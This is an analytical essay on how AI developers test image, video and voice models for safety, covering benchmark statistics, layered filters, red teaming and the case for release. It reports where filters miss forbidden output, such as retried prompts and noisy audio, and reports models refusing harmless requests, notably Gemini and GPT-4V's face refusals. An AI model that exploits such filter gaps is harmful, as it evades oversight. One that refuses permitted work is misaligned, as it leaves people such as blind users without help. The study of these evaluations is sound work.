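The scores had left little room for improvement. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 94.6% for GPT-4o and 98.8% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 on illicit content, and 95.6% and 100%, respectively, on attack planning.

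OpenAI's explanation is less convincing than the scores. It works only if a model that handles a written request safely will also do so when half of the request is in a picture. Google's text-only safety training had failed on such requests, and OpenAI built its picture puzzles because it could not take this for granted either. The general tests consist of difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI does not say how many of them include a picture, and if few do, they are a poor substitute. (When it forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the rules in real traffic, it left out conversations with images altogether.)

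The vision sections of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards also give no scores for the tests most specific to pictures, such as naming strangers, guessing someone's job or finding where a photograph was taken. OpenAI may still run such tests internally, but readers can learn more about whether GPT-4V, a model from 2023, would identify a stranger in a photograph than about whether GPT-5.6 would.

### What a score near 99% can distinguish

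These tests can detect large differences. The June update of GPT-5.5 Instant raised its self-harm score from 86.8% to 93.8%, which roughly halved the failures. A newer model can also score lower than an older one. On hate, Wizwand lists 98.9% for GPT-4o and 93.5% for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret, partly because they can arise by chance. If a model scores 99% on a test with 1,000 answers, its true rate on prompts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 98.2% to 99.5%. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in its image tests, but a score of 99.9% is possible only with at least 667 graded answers, because with fewer, a single failure would lower the score to 99.8% or less.

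Suppose one model is safe 99% of the time and another 98%. The second produces twice as many harmful answers, which matters a great deal for a product with a billion users. A tester would need about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if GPT-4V had refused 100 out of 100 requests for ungrounded inferences (OpenAI does not give the real number), its true failure rate could still have been as high as 3%.

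OpenAI's tests are evidently large enough to detect some changes of about one percentage point. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna both scored 98.6% on erotic content in July, so later models could have gained at most 1.4 points, yet OpenAI found the successors' improvement significant.

Scores can change because the measurement changes, and adding more prompts would not fix this. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 98.1% on hateful image requests in April and 99.9% in July. That 1.8-point difference is as large as the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the July results. OpenAI says that it retests the latest version of each older model and that scores vary, but it does not explain this case.

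The grading may be part of the reason. GPT-5.5 had also scored badly on hate in a text test in April, at 86.8%. OpenAI investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations, but the grader had counted them as failures. If a model really fails only once in a hundred answers, a few grading mistakes per hundred can outnumber the real failures.

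A model that refuses too much can also score high, because every prompt in the image tests is a forbidden request. OpenAI checks for over-refusal elsewhere and found the GPT-6 models less likely than their predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but it gives no separate result for requests with pictures. It says some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores on tests that try to defeat its safety training may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

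The choice of prompts also limits what image tests can show. OpenAI built harder text tests because its models were doing so well on the old ones that the results were no longer informative. On the harder tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% for gore, down from 80.0% for GPT-5.5, and Luna scored 58.5%. OpenAI reports no equivalent set of hard cases for images, and its image tests have no category for gore. If the GPT-5.6 models have the same weakness when someone sends them a photograph of an accident, their image scores would not show it.

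## Tests of models that make images, video and speech

When a model makes pictures, its developer can inspect each one before the user sees it. OpenAI therefore mostly reports results for image and video generators with their filters on, while for models that read images it mostly reports results for the model's own answers. Speech is harder to inspect in time because the user hears the start of a sentence before the model has finished it.

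### One request through four checks

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague on a beach and types "take off the towel". In the checks OpenAI describes for Images 2.5, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies, before anything reaches the image model. This check should block an openly sexual request, but it might allow "take off the towel", since the towel could be lying on a chair.

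The system also checks the uploaded photograph, and should block one that already breaks the rules but allow a holiday snapshot. A combined check then assesses the text and the photograph together, and is the most likely to detect that the edit would undress a real person. If the request passes these checks, the model generates the image, and a final check examines it before the user sees it.

A single multimodal model monitors the image model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) mentions only the policies and does not list a combined check for malicious edits. The additions make sense because, in the beach example, neither the words nor the photograph breaks a rule alone.

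A picture that passes every check still contains an invisible watermark and metadata about its origin. These could help the colleague prove the picture is fake, but they would not stop it from circulating.

OpenAI gives no separate result for edits like this one. Its test counts "image-based requests" under "other", so the figures don't show how well the combined check works.

### The results for Images 2.5

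In OpenAI's adversarial test, Sunburst, the main model in the release, produced a safe picture for 77.0% of prompts across all categories. The filters blocked 21.9%. In the remaining 1.09% of cases, an unsafe picture would have reached the user. The rate was 1.41% for Flare, the second model in the release, and 1.64% for Images 2.0.

Every column in the table gives a percentage of prompts except the last, which shows roughly how often Sunburst's filters missed something they should have caught. OpenAI does not report this figure. It is the percentage of unsafe pictures shown divided by the sum of unsafe pictures shown and prompts blocked. For the whole test, that is 1.09 / (21.9 + 1.09), or about 4.7%.

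| Category | Safe picture (Sunburst) | Blocked (Sunburst) | Unsafe picture shown (Sunburst) | Unsafe picture shown (Flare) | Unsafe picture shown (Images 2.0) | Estimated share missed by filters (Sunburst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.64 | 4.7 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 2.07 | 0.6 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 3.8 |
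| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.56 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 4.8 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 3.7 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 6.2 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 21.9 |
| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 1.53 | 2.08 | 6.4 |

The estimates in the last column are probably too low. The filters block some prompts before the model generates an image, and a few of those prompts would have produced safe images anyway.

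The system is weakest on wrongdoing. The model produced safe pictures 86.9% of the time in this category, which is better than average, but when it didn't, the filters missed about 22% of cases. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that nudity and blood are visible in the picture, while a diagram that helps someone commit a crime can look like any other diagram. If so, making the last check better at recognising objects would not be enough to fix the problem.

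The card for Images 2.5 has no separate row for child sexual abuse. OpenAI says it runs several sets of tests for high-risk categories involving minors, but the card doesn't include the results. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a separate model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. That card covers offline and online evaluations and the classifier's performance across demographic groups.

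### How few pictures the percentages represent

OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used. The smallest test that fits all its rounded percentages has about 2,200 prompts, with 24 unsafe pictures from Sunburst and 36 from Images 2.0, though some larger tests would fit too. If these inferred counts are right, Sunburst's true rate of unsafe pictures on prompts of this kind could plausibly be from 0.7% to 1.6%.

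The individual categories are even smaller. The failure rates for sexual content, 2.07% for Images 2.0 and 0.52% for Sunburst, would fit four failures and one failure on a set of 193 prompts. The fourfold drop could therefore come from a difference of three pictures.

The extremism figures are consistent with a test set of as few as 39 prompts. A system that failed 5% of the time would still pass all 39 about once in seven attempts. Zero failures in a set that small is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, so the best score in the table is one of the least informative.

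The figures for wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts, of which the filters blocked 25 and missed seven. The true share missed could then be from roughly 10% to 40%. Even the low end is about twice the estimate for the whole test, so the filters probably are weaker in this category.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in unsafe pictures between Images 2.0 and either new model, overall or in any category. It used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their results differ. Images 2.0 failed on 36 prompts and Sunburst on 24. If Images 2.0 had also failed on all 24 of Sunburst's prompts, the difference would easily have been significant. Because it wasn't, Sunburst must have failed on at least 10 prompts that Images 2.0 handled safely.

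Either the new version has many weaknesses that the old one lacked, or luck plays a large part in which prompts get through. The second possibility is worrying because an image generator can draw a different picture each time it gets the same prompt, so a user whose request fails can try again. A test that runs each prompt once would understate what a persistent user could get.

Some of the other changes were statistically significant. Sunburst turned more of the forbidden prompts into safe pictures than Images 2.0 did (77.0% against 75.2%), with the clearest gain on hate (87.7% against 82.7%). OpenAI found 12 significant results in 60 comparisons. It didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about three. The evidence that the new models draw more safe pictures is therefore much stronger than the evidence that users see fewer unsafe ones.

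Grading errors could matter more than any of this. OpenAI warns that its automatic policy labels may be wrong. If the software labelled about 1,700 of Sunburst's pictures safe and 1% of those labels were wrong, another 17 pictures would be unsafe. Sunburst's total would rise from 24 to 41, more than the 36 recorded for Images 2.0.

### Where the filters missed on Images 2.0

OpenAI published a more detailed breakdown for Images 2.0 in April. The company generated pictures from adversarial prompts, had an automatic grader judge each one ten times, and used the consensus. It then measured how many of the forbidden pictures each layer of filters would have caught. Repeated judgements reduce random mistakes, but they don't help if the grader consistently misunderstands a kind of picture.

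OpenAI tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it generates an image. Thinking mode produced so few prohibited images on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
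| Of those, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The filters missed forbidden pictures three times as often in thinking mode as in standard mode, but the final share of unsafe pictures was almost the same. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to respond to forbidden requests with harmless pictures. The forbidden pictures it still made were probably less obvious and so harder for a filter to recognise. A filter's detection rate therefore depends on the model whose pictures it checks, and can fall when that model becomes safer.

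In standard mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden pictures, but the prompt check caught 60 of them (69%), only a little below the 77.2% it caught of all forbidden pictures. If the two checks mostly missed the same pictures, the prompt check would have caught few of the 87. This is good evidence for using several layers of checks, at least against prompts like these.

OpenAI counted a picture as a safe output if the grader found no violation or if a filter caught it, so this measure does not penalise over-refusal.

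The final failure rate for Images 2.0 in standard mode was 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September, when OpenAI used the model as the baseline for Images 2.5. OpenAI had changed how it measured the outcomes, so the increase doesn't mean the product had become less safe. The increase is larger than the September difference between Images 2.0 and Sunburst, which is a good reason not to compare rates from different cards.

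### The move to Images 2.6

OpenAI released a newer version, Images 2.6, with its own system card on November 4. The September results for Images 2.5 can't show whether the newer version is safer, because OpenAI says they apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the models and safeguards it tested.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people were making more than 3 billion pictures a week in September, and by the release of Images 2.6 the total was 4 billion. If the rate of harm in ordinary use stayed the same, the weekly number of harmful pictures rose by up to a third in two months.

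OpenAI also gave Images 2.6 more precise editing and the ability to make short animations. A check designed for still pictures could miss an act that no single frame of an animation reveals, such as a gesture that becomes a threat only when it is complete. OpenAI had already faced this problem with video.

### Sora 2's tests before release

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes tests of a model that generates video with synchronised sound. OpenAI gathered thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to do whatever the user asks. The company graded the resulting videos and then checked whether its filters made the right decision about each.

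The test therefore measured the filters, not how safely the model behaves without them. Its failure rates are not comparable with the 1.09% for Images 2.5, because the total behind that figure includes all the prompts that the image model handled safely without filters. The closest equivalent for Images 2.5 is the estimated 4.7% that its filters missed.

| Category | Unsafe videos let through (%) | Harmless videos blocked (%) |
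|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 3.96 | 3.80 |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Self-harm | 0.30 | 5.40 |
| Violence and gore | 4.90 | 3.00 |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 4.48 | 1.33 |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18 | 0.89 |

Unlike the main image results, these include over-refusal. The filters missed the smallest share of unsafe videos in the self-harm category but also blocked the largest share of harmless ones, as would be expected if OpenAI had made that filter especially strict. A film student might have a scene about grief blocked as a result. Strictness doesn't explain all the results, though, because the filters had lower rates of both errors on sexual videos that used a real person's likeness than on those that didn't. OpenAI's additional classifiers for videos of real people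 may explain the difference.

Even a small rate of over-refusal can affect many people. If 1% of a million videos were forbidden, a filter with the failure rates in the first row would block 9,604 of the 10,000 forbidden videos and let 396 through. It would also block 37,620 harmless videos, or about four for every forbidden one it stopped. The real number of harmless videos blocked would probably be lower, because the harmless videos in a test like this tend to resemble forbidden ones more than ordinary videos do.

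The results for unsafe videos may slightly overstate how well the filters work. OpenAI used red teaming both to find test prompts and to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds. It does not say whether it used separate prompts for each purpose. If the two sets overlapped, the filters had an advantage on the test that they would not have against a user who tries something new.

### What Sora 2's rules covered and its scores did not

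The table has no row for harmless-looking videos of people who never agreed to appear in them. A filter can't identify these by examining the video, since whether a clip of someone dancing is a violation depends on whether that person gave permission. OpenAI also says some deceptive content depends so much on context that classifiers can't easily detect it.

OpenAI dealt with much of this risk by leaving features out. At launch, users could not turn one video into another or generate public figures from a written description. OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people and blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control how others used their likeness. Leaving out a feature is cruder than filtering its results, but it's more dependable because a filter can miss harmful content.

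Some of the rules still depended on detection, because the system can block depictions of a real person who has not opted in only if it recognizes that the person is real. OpenAI did not publish how often it did so, or how often users got around the block on public figures by describing them without using their names.

The safeguards for minors worked in a similar way. OpenAI barred children under 13 and applied stricter filters to users who seemed to be under 18. If an uploaded picture appeared to include a minor, the system tightened the limits on any video based on it, whatever the user's age. The public feed was meant to be suitable for teenagers even when an adult was watching. OpenAI also limited how adults could find or contact teenagers and added parental controls. The first Sora, released in December 2024, was for adults only. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* reports that red teamers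 in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations before that launch.

OpenAI published no accuracy figures for Sora 2's age checks either, though several of the protections work only if the system recognises that a user is a teenager. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult would lose the stricter filters but keep the protection of the public feed.

Later rules gave people more control over their likeness. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* says people could see all videos that used their character, including other users' drafts, and could delete or report any of them. They could also choose stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. These controls would not help someone whose likeness appeared in a video without the system recognising it as theirs. A note on the web page for OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* says the Sora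 product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026.

### GPT-4o's voice

For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They worked in four phases between March and June. In the first phase, ten people tested an early version that could handle only one prompt and one reply per conversation. In the last, 65 people held live conversations through the iPhone app. OpenAI turned many of the red teamers' findings into repeatable tests.

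One risk was voice imitation, which could help a fraudster impersonate someone. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices recorded with actors. A separate filter checked the audio as the model spoke and ended the conversation if the voice changed. To test the filter, OpenAI used other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and a selection of human recordings.

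In the test, the filter missed no meaningful deviations, but 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. Those percentages depend on how many real deviations the test included. OpenAI describes accidental imitation as rare, so a much larger share of the alarms could have been false in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledged that it was cutting off more conversations than necessary, particularly in languages other than English.

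OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to identify famous quotations but not to identify people by their voices. If an unknown person recited "four score and seven years ago", the model was supposed to name Abraham Lincoln as the source. If a celebrity read out an ordinary sentence, it was supposed to refuse to say who was speaking. Training raised correct refusals from 83% in an early version to 98% at launch, and correct answers from 70% to 83%. Both rates rose, so OpenAI had not simply taught the model to refuse more often.

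OpenAI made a similar distinction for personal traits. It counted guesses about a speaker's intelligence, religion, occupation or criminal history as ungrounded inferences, which GPT-4o should refuse to make. A voice contains evidence about accent and perhaps nationality, so the model could answer questions about those if it hedged, for example by saying someone sounded British. The model's accuracy rose from 60% in the early version to 84% at release.

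That figure combines two very different mistakes. A model could hurt someone by guessing at their criminal history, but refusing to discuss an accent is only mildly annoying. A reader can't tell from the combined score which mistake made up most of the remaining 16%.

*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), a study by outside researchers, reports that the model almost always refused to classify speakers by age or gender, which the testers regarded as ungrounded inference. This greater caution doesn't contradict OpenAI's 84%, since a plain request to classify someone is easy to recognise and OpenAI's test also included questions that the model should answer. The model refused to classify age even though a voice offers some evidence of it, so a product that needs to treat children differently would have to get that information another way.

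### Turning text tests into speech

For most other harms, OpenAI reused its text tests. It converted the written prompts to speech with Voice Engine, its software for generating voices, played them to GPT-4o and graded a transcript of the reply. It could then compare results on the same test in text and audio. GPT-4o avoided giving unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, and it complied with 81% of harmless requests in text and 82% in audio.

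OpenAI concluded that the model's training to refuse harmful text had carried over well to speech. That is a fair conclusion, and the result was not guaranteed, since Google's text-only safety training had failed when requests included pictures. Still, safe answers fell from 95% to 93%, so unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%, an increase of two fifths. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

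The company used the same method to check whether GPT-4o treated speakers differently. It generated prompts in 27 voices based on people from many countries and compared the results with those for three of its preset voices. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices, and its safety behaviour did not vary. However, all the recordings were synthetic and in English.

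Synthetic prompts leave out much of what happens when people talk. OpenAI's examples are intonation, emotion, background noise and people talking over one another. Some written material, such as equations and computer code, doesn't convert well to speech, so OpenAI avoided those tasks or rewrote them. When GPT-4o got an answer wrong, the cause could have been the software that read the question aloud.

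The filter for erotic and violent speech had a related limitation. It worked from a transcript of the user's request, so it could detect a request for an erotic story but not whether the model was reading an innocent sentence in a seductive voice.

Red teamers also got GPT-4o to repeat false claims and invent conspiracy theories, and some worried that an emotional voice would make these more convincing. OpenAI tested part of this concern in a study of political persuasion with more than 3,800 people in the United States. Recordings of GPT-4o shifted opinions 78% as much as recordings of a person, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were close to zero. These results are reassuring about a single exposure to a 2024 voice, but less so about daily conversations with an AI voice.

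The most important gap in the tests was that the prompts from Voice Engine were clean and uninterrupted. OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o became less safe when the recording was poor, noisy or echoing, or when someone interrupted the model. The tests would not reveal these problems, so the 93% was measured under better conditions than a user would have in a car or a crowded kitchen. OpenAI has since used recordings of real conversations to test the GPT-Live models.

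## The case for releasing on this evidence

OpenAI and Google release models that still fail some of their own tests for everyday harm. Neither company sets out its reasons in one place, but the argument running through their system cards, reports and blog posts is roughly this:

1. The developer has listed the harms it could foresee and tested for them.
2. Several safeguards stand between a bad request and a victim, so one failure is rarely enough to hurt anyone.
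3. The new model is no worse than the one people already use.
4. Access widens in stages, so problems appear while few people are exposed to them.
5. Monitoring after launch catches what the tests missed.
6. Delay has costs, because people go without something useful.

The conclusion that the developer may release the model also depends on the premise that the remaining harm is small compared with the benefit. Developers rarely state this premise, but it is needed because a model could meet all six conditions and still do more harm than good.

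### Which premises the tests support

The published tests most strongly support the second premise, at least for image generators. When OpenAI tried to make Images 2.5 produce forbidden pictures, the filters caught most of the model's mistakes, and 1.09% of attempts would have shown the user an unsafe picture. The evidence for chatbots is thinner. OpenAI runs its main content tests on the model alone, so the scores don't show how much the filters would catch.

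The first premise is partly supported. System cards show that developers test for the harms on their lists, but no test can show that a list is complete. Readers can check the third premise because it is a claim about measurements, and it is sometimes false.

The fifth premise depends mostly on trust. Google says it continuously monitors usage logs, user feedback and social media. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, promises continued monitoring after launch but gives no failure rate at which the company would act.

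The sixth is partly a judgement about values. Google's version is that responsibility includes "enabling broad access to these tools" as well as stopping bad outcomes. Few would deny that in general, but it is difficult to say what people lose if a particular model arrives a month late. The loss is surely different for a tool that describes the world to blind people than for a slightly better picture generator.

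The premises can partly make up for one another. For example, an incomplete list matters less if early users find the missing harms. But the safeguards are less independent than they look. The same list shapes the tests, the filters and the monitoring, so a harm that nobody thought of could get past all three.

### Staged access: GPT-4V

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and released it in September 2023. In between, it gave several groups of users early access. From March to early August 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried Be My AI. By September the group had grown to 16,000, and Be My Eyes had 500,000 blind and low-vision users waiting for access.

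The testers reported invented details, basic errors and limits set by the product's design or OpenAI's rules. According to OpenAI, the errors became rarer and less serious during the trial, the model got better at reading printed text, and its descriptions improved. The model's refusal to describe faces also came up in the trial. A refusal test would have recorded this as a success, and it took blind users to explain how it disadvantaged them.

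The larger group mattered because rare failures were more likely to occur in it. Suppose the tool made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 descriptions. At the rate the 16,000 testers were using it, the mistake would happen two or three times a day. With 200 testers, it would happen about once a month. Someone would still have to notice the mistake, which is difficult because a blind user often can't compare a description with the photograph. The person who complained about the imaginary dish presumably learned of the error from a waiter or a companion.

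OpenAI also gave more than a thousand other early testers access over three months. It refined its tests using a sample of their requests, which included questions about diagnoses, treatment and taking medicines. OpenAI looked particularly at pictures of children and at guesses about people's feelings or health. It also searched for requests like "solve this puzzle" to find out how often people wanted help with CAPTCHAs.

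So this case supports the fourth premise, because early access changed both the product and what OpenAI tested. But early access is better at finding accidents than misuse. Volunteers who join a trial of a tool for blind people are unlikely to include many stalkers, and a stalker who did join would not report that the tool had helped them stalk someone. OpenAI had to rely on red teamers to find deliberate misuse.

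Developers still widen access in steps. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, after several weeks of looking for weaknesses, the GPT-5.6 models would have a limited preview before general release. Google expands its products region by region to allow time for safety work in different languages.

### GPT-5.5 Instant: worse on gore and sexual content

A developer deciding whether to replace a model has good reason to compare the new one with the old, because if it holds the new model back, people will keep using the old one, with its faults. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers an image generator, therefore focuses on "marginal risks", those the new generator adds.

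GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, is a hard case for this reasoning because the company's own tests showed that it was worse in two ways. The table gives the percentage of safe answers from four versions of the Instant model on difficult text conversations drawn from real use. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it replaced. (There was no GPT-5.4 Instant.)

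| Kind of content | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Version 5.3 | Version 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3* |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| Self-harm | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 92.1 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
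| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |

The share of unsafe answers rose from 13.3% to 29.7% on gore and from 14.3% to 19.4% on sexual content. OpenAI reported both increases and released the model with an extra filter meant to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users. It added further limits on sexual content and gore for people it believed to be under 18.

OpenAI in effect substituted the second premise for the third, reasoning that another safeguard would make up for the model's worse handling of sexual requests. That may well be true. In Images 2.5, filters provide most of the protection against sexual pictures, and they work well. But OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant without its filters and gave no before-and-after figures for the new filter, so readers have to take OpenAI's word for this. The card describes no extra protection for adults who encounter gore.

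A reasonable defence of the release is that OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. Its gore policy also covers only gratuitously graphic content, not help with actual violence, which falls under other categories. An adult who asks for a gory story and gets one is not harmed much. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes roughly this view of a later model's gore scores. He isn't worried about gore itself, but calls it "a canary" because a developer that can't control gore may be failing to control other things.

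GPT-5.5 Instant also made significantly fewer factual errors than its predecessor, with the clearest gains on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On the version of HealthBench for clinicians' work, its score rose from 32.9 to 38.4. If millions of people ask a chatbot about their health, more accurate answers could easily prevent more harm than some extra gore causes. A developer has to check whether a model is worse than before on each harm separately and then weigh the results against one another, and OpenAI doesn't show how it did this.

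Scores fell in four of the other six categories, and OpenAI called them all comparable to the old model's because none of the changes was statistically significant. But a small test can easily miss a real decline. The extremism scores are consistent with a test of just 53 conversations, in which the drop from 100% to 94.3% would be three failures. That could be luck, or the model could be considerably worse. To show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, researchers decide in advance how much worse would be tolerable and recruit enough patients to rule that out, but OpenAI's comparison does not do this.

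### When the comparisons form a chain

If the first model in a series was poor, showing that each successor is no worse than the one before proves only that the latest is no worse than the first. It may not prove even that, because each comparison can miss a small decline, and small declines add up.

The scores for sexual content involving minors may be an example. They fell at every step, from 92.4% to 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0%, so the share of unsafe answers rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. OpenAI tested the last step and found no significant change. The scores are consistent with a test set of about 120 conversations. On a set of that size, a simple statistical comparison finds no significant change at any single step, but a drop as large as the one from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

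When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March, it reported that the model did worse than both of its predecessors on sexual content in general, and it pointed to filters in ChatGPT as the remedy. Two months later, it used GPT-5.3 Instant as the baseline for GPT-5.5 Instant. That comparison shows a moderate increase in unsafe answers, from 14.3% to 19.4%, but the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2 Instant, which produced 6.0%.

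The choice of baseline can also make a model look better or worse. In August, OpenAI ran several generations of models through the same updated version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on gore and 91.4% on sexual content. OpenAI reported these as significant declines from the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 82.7% and 97.0%. That update had fixed most of the problems in the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 60.4% and 83.6%. A comparison with the original would have shown large improvements, so OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the one that made its new model look worse.

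A fixed minimum score would prevent this kind of gradual decline, since every model would have to reach the same score however badly its predecessor did. Google says it has launch thresholds like this for child safety. Even a fixed reference model would help, provided the developer ran it on each new version of the test.

### What refusals cost blind users

Some people think developers already restrict their models too much. They argue that the tests count every refusal as harmless, even though refusals often leave someone worse off.

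Blind users of GPT-4V had a strong case for its release. Jonathan Mosen, the blind chief executive of an employment agency, tried the tool before its general release, according to a New York Times story reprinted by Deccan Herald. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* reports that he found it extraordinary and was disappointed when it stopped giving him information about people's faces. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to become a facial recognition machine.

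David Redmond, writing for the sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, describes heated arguments in Facebook groups, where some people blamed Be My Eyes for taking away a tool that had changed their lives. One tester had told the company, "I never emotionally understood the power of a picture before this service." The tester had used it to get descriptions of relatives, including some who had died.

Be My Eyes sided with users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It distinguished describing a person from identifying one, which raises complicated legal questions. Without descriptions, it said, blind people find it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs and social media.

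OpenAI's worries were legitimate. The people in the photographs hadn't consented, privacy laws differ between countries, and a model may describe faces in a biased way. But the restriction covered far more than requests to name strangers. It applied equally to a blind woman asking whether her make-up was smudged and a man trying to learn the name of someone he had seen on a train. The woman's request has an obvious benefit and threatens nobody's privacy.

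OpenAI acknowledged that its refusals for pictures of people were broad and imperfect, and publicly asked whether blind people should receive special consideration. Blind people have since been able to use Be My Eyes to learn how they look, though they don't always like the model's descriptions.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google suspended the Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid the known failings of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted it to work for users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be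 of one ethnicity.

Google's tuning made Gemini show a range of people even when the request clearly ruled this out, as with "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some innocent prompts. The results were sometimes inaccurate or offensive. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the company had got it wrong and promised better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming.

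People who want fewer restrictions can fairly point out that Google caused this harm by trying to prevent another one it had identified, stereotyping. The harder Google pushed for variety, the better Gemini would have scored on a test that measured how varied the people were in pictures of "a doctor" or "a football team". To catch the mistake, testers would also have needed prompts where variety was wrong, and harmless prompts to check for needless refusals.

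The episode also counts against the first premise of the case for release. Google had an elaborate procedure for assessing harms before launch, but the feature still failed, and users noticed almost immediately. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but would not promise that Gemini would never again produce something offensive.

### OpenAI's case for looser rules

OpenAI made the most direct argument for permissiveness in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, defended the rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang wrote that AI lab employees should not decide what everyone else may create, because their imagination is limited and after each launch they discover good uses they had not thought of.

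Jang also objected to how developers usually weigh harms. When staff ask whether the world needs a better tool for making memes, given that memes can hurt people, they are asking whether small everyday pleasures are worth the risk of a hypothetical worst case. The answer will nearly always be no, even though a great many people would have enjoyed those pleasures. Nobody sees the pictures that a refusal prevented, so what people lose through caution stays hidden.

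Some of the old refusals were themselves insulting. The earlier model would not "make this person's eyes look more Asian" or make someone heavier, and these refusals implied that something was wrong with looking Asian or being heavy. Under the new policy, OpenAI tried to separate its staff's discomfort from real harm. It allowed hate symbols in educational and cultural settings while working on ways to detect abuse. It permitted pictures of public figures and let anyone who didn't want to be depicted opt out. It kept stricter rules for people under 18.

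The opt-out shows where this reasoning is weakest. It spares OpenAI from deciding who counts as important, but the people depicted have to opt out themselves, and they must first learn that the list exists. And when an image benefits one person and harms another, as with a humiliating picture of a politician, users' enjoyment of their freedom isn't enough to justify allowing it.

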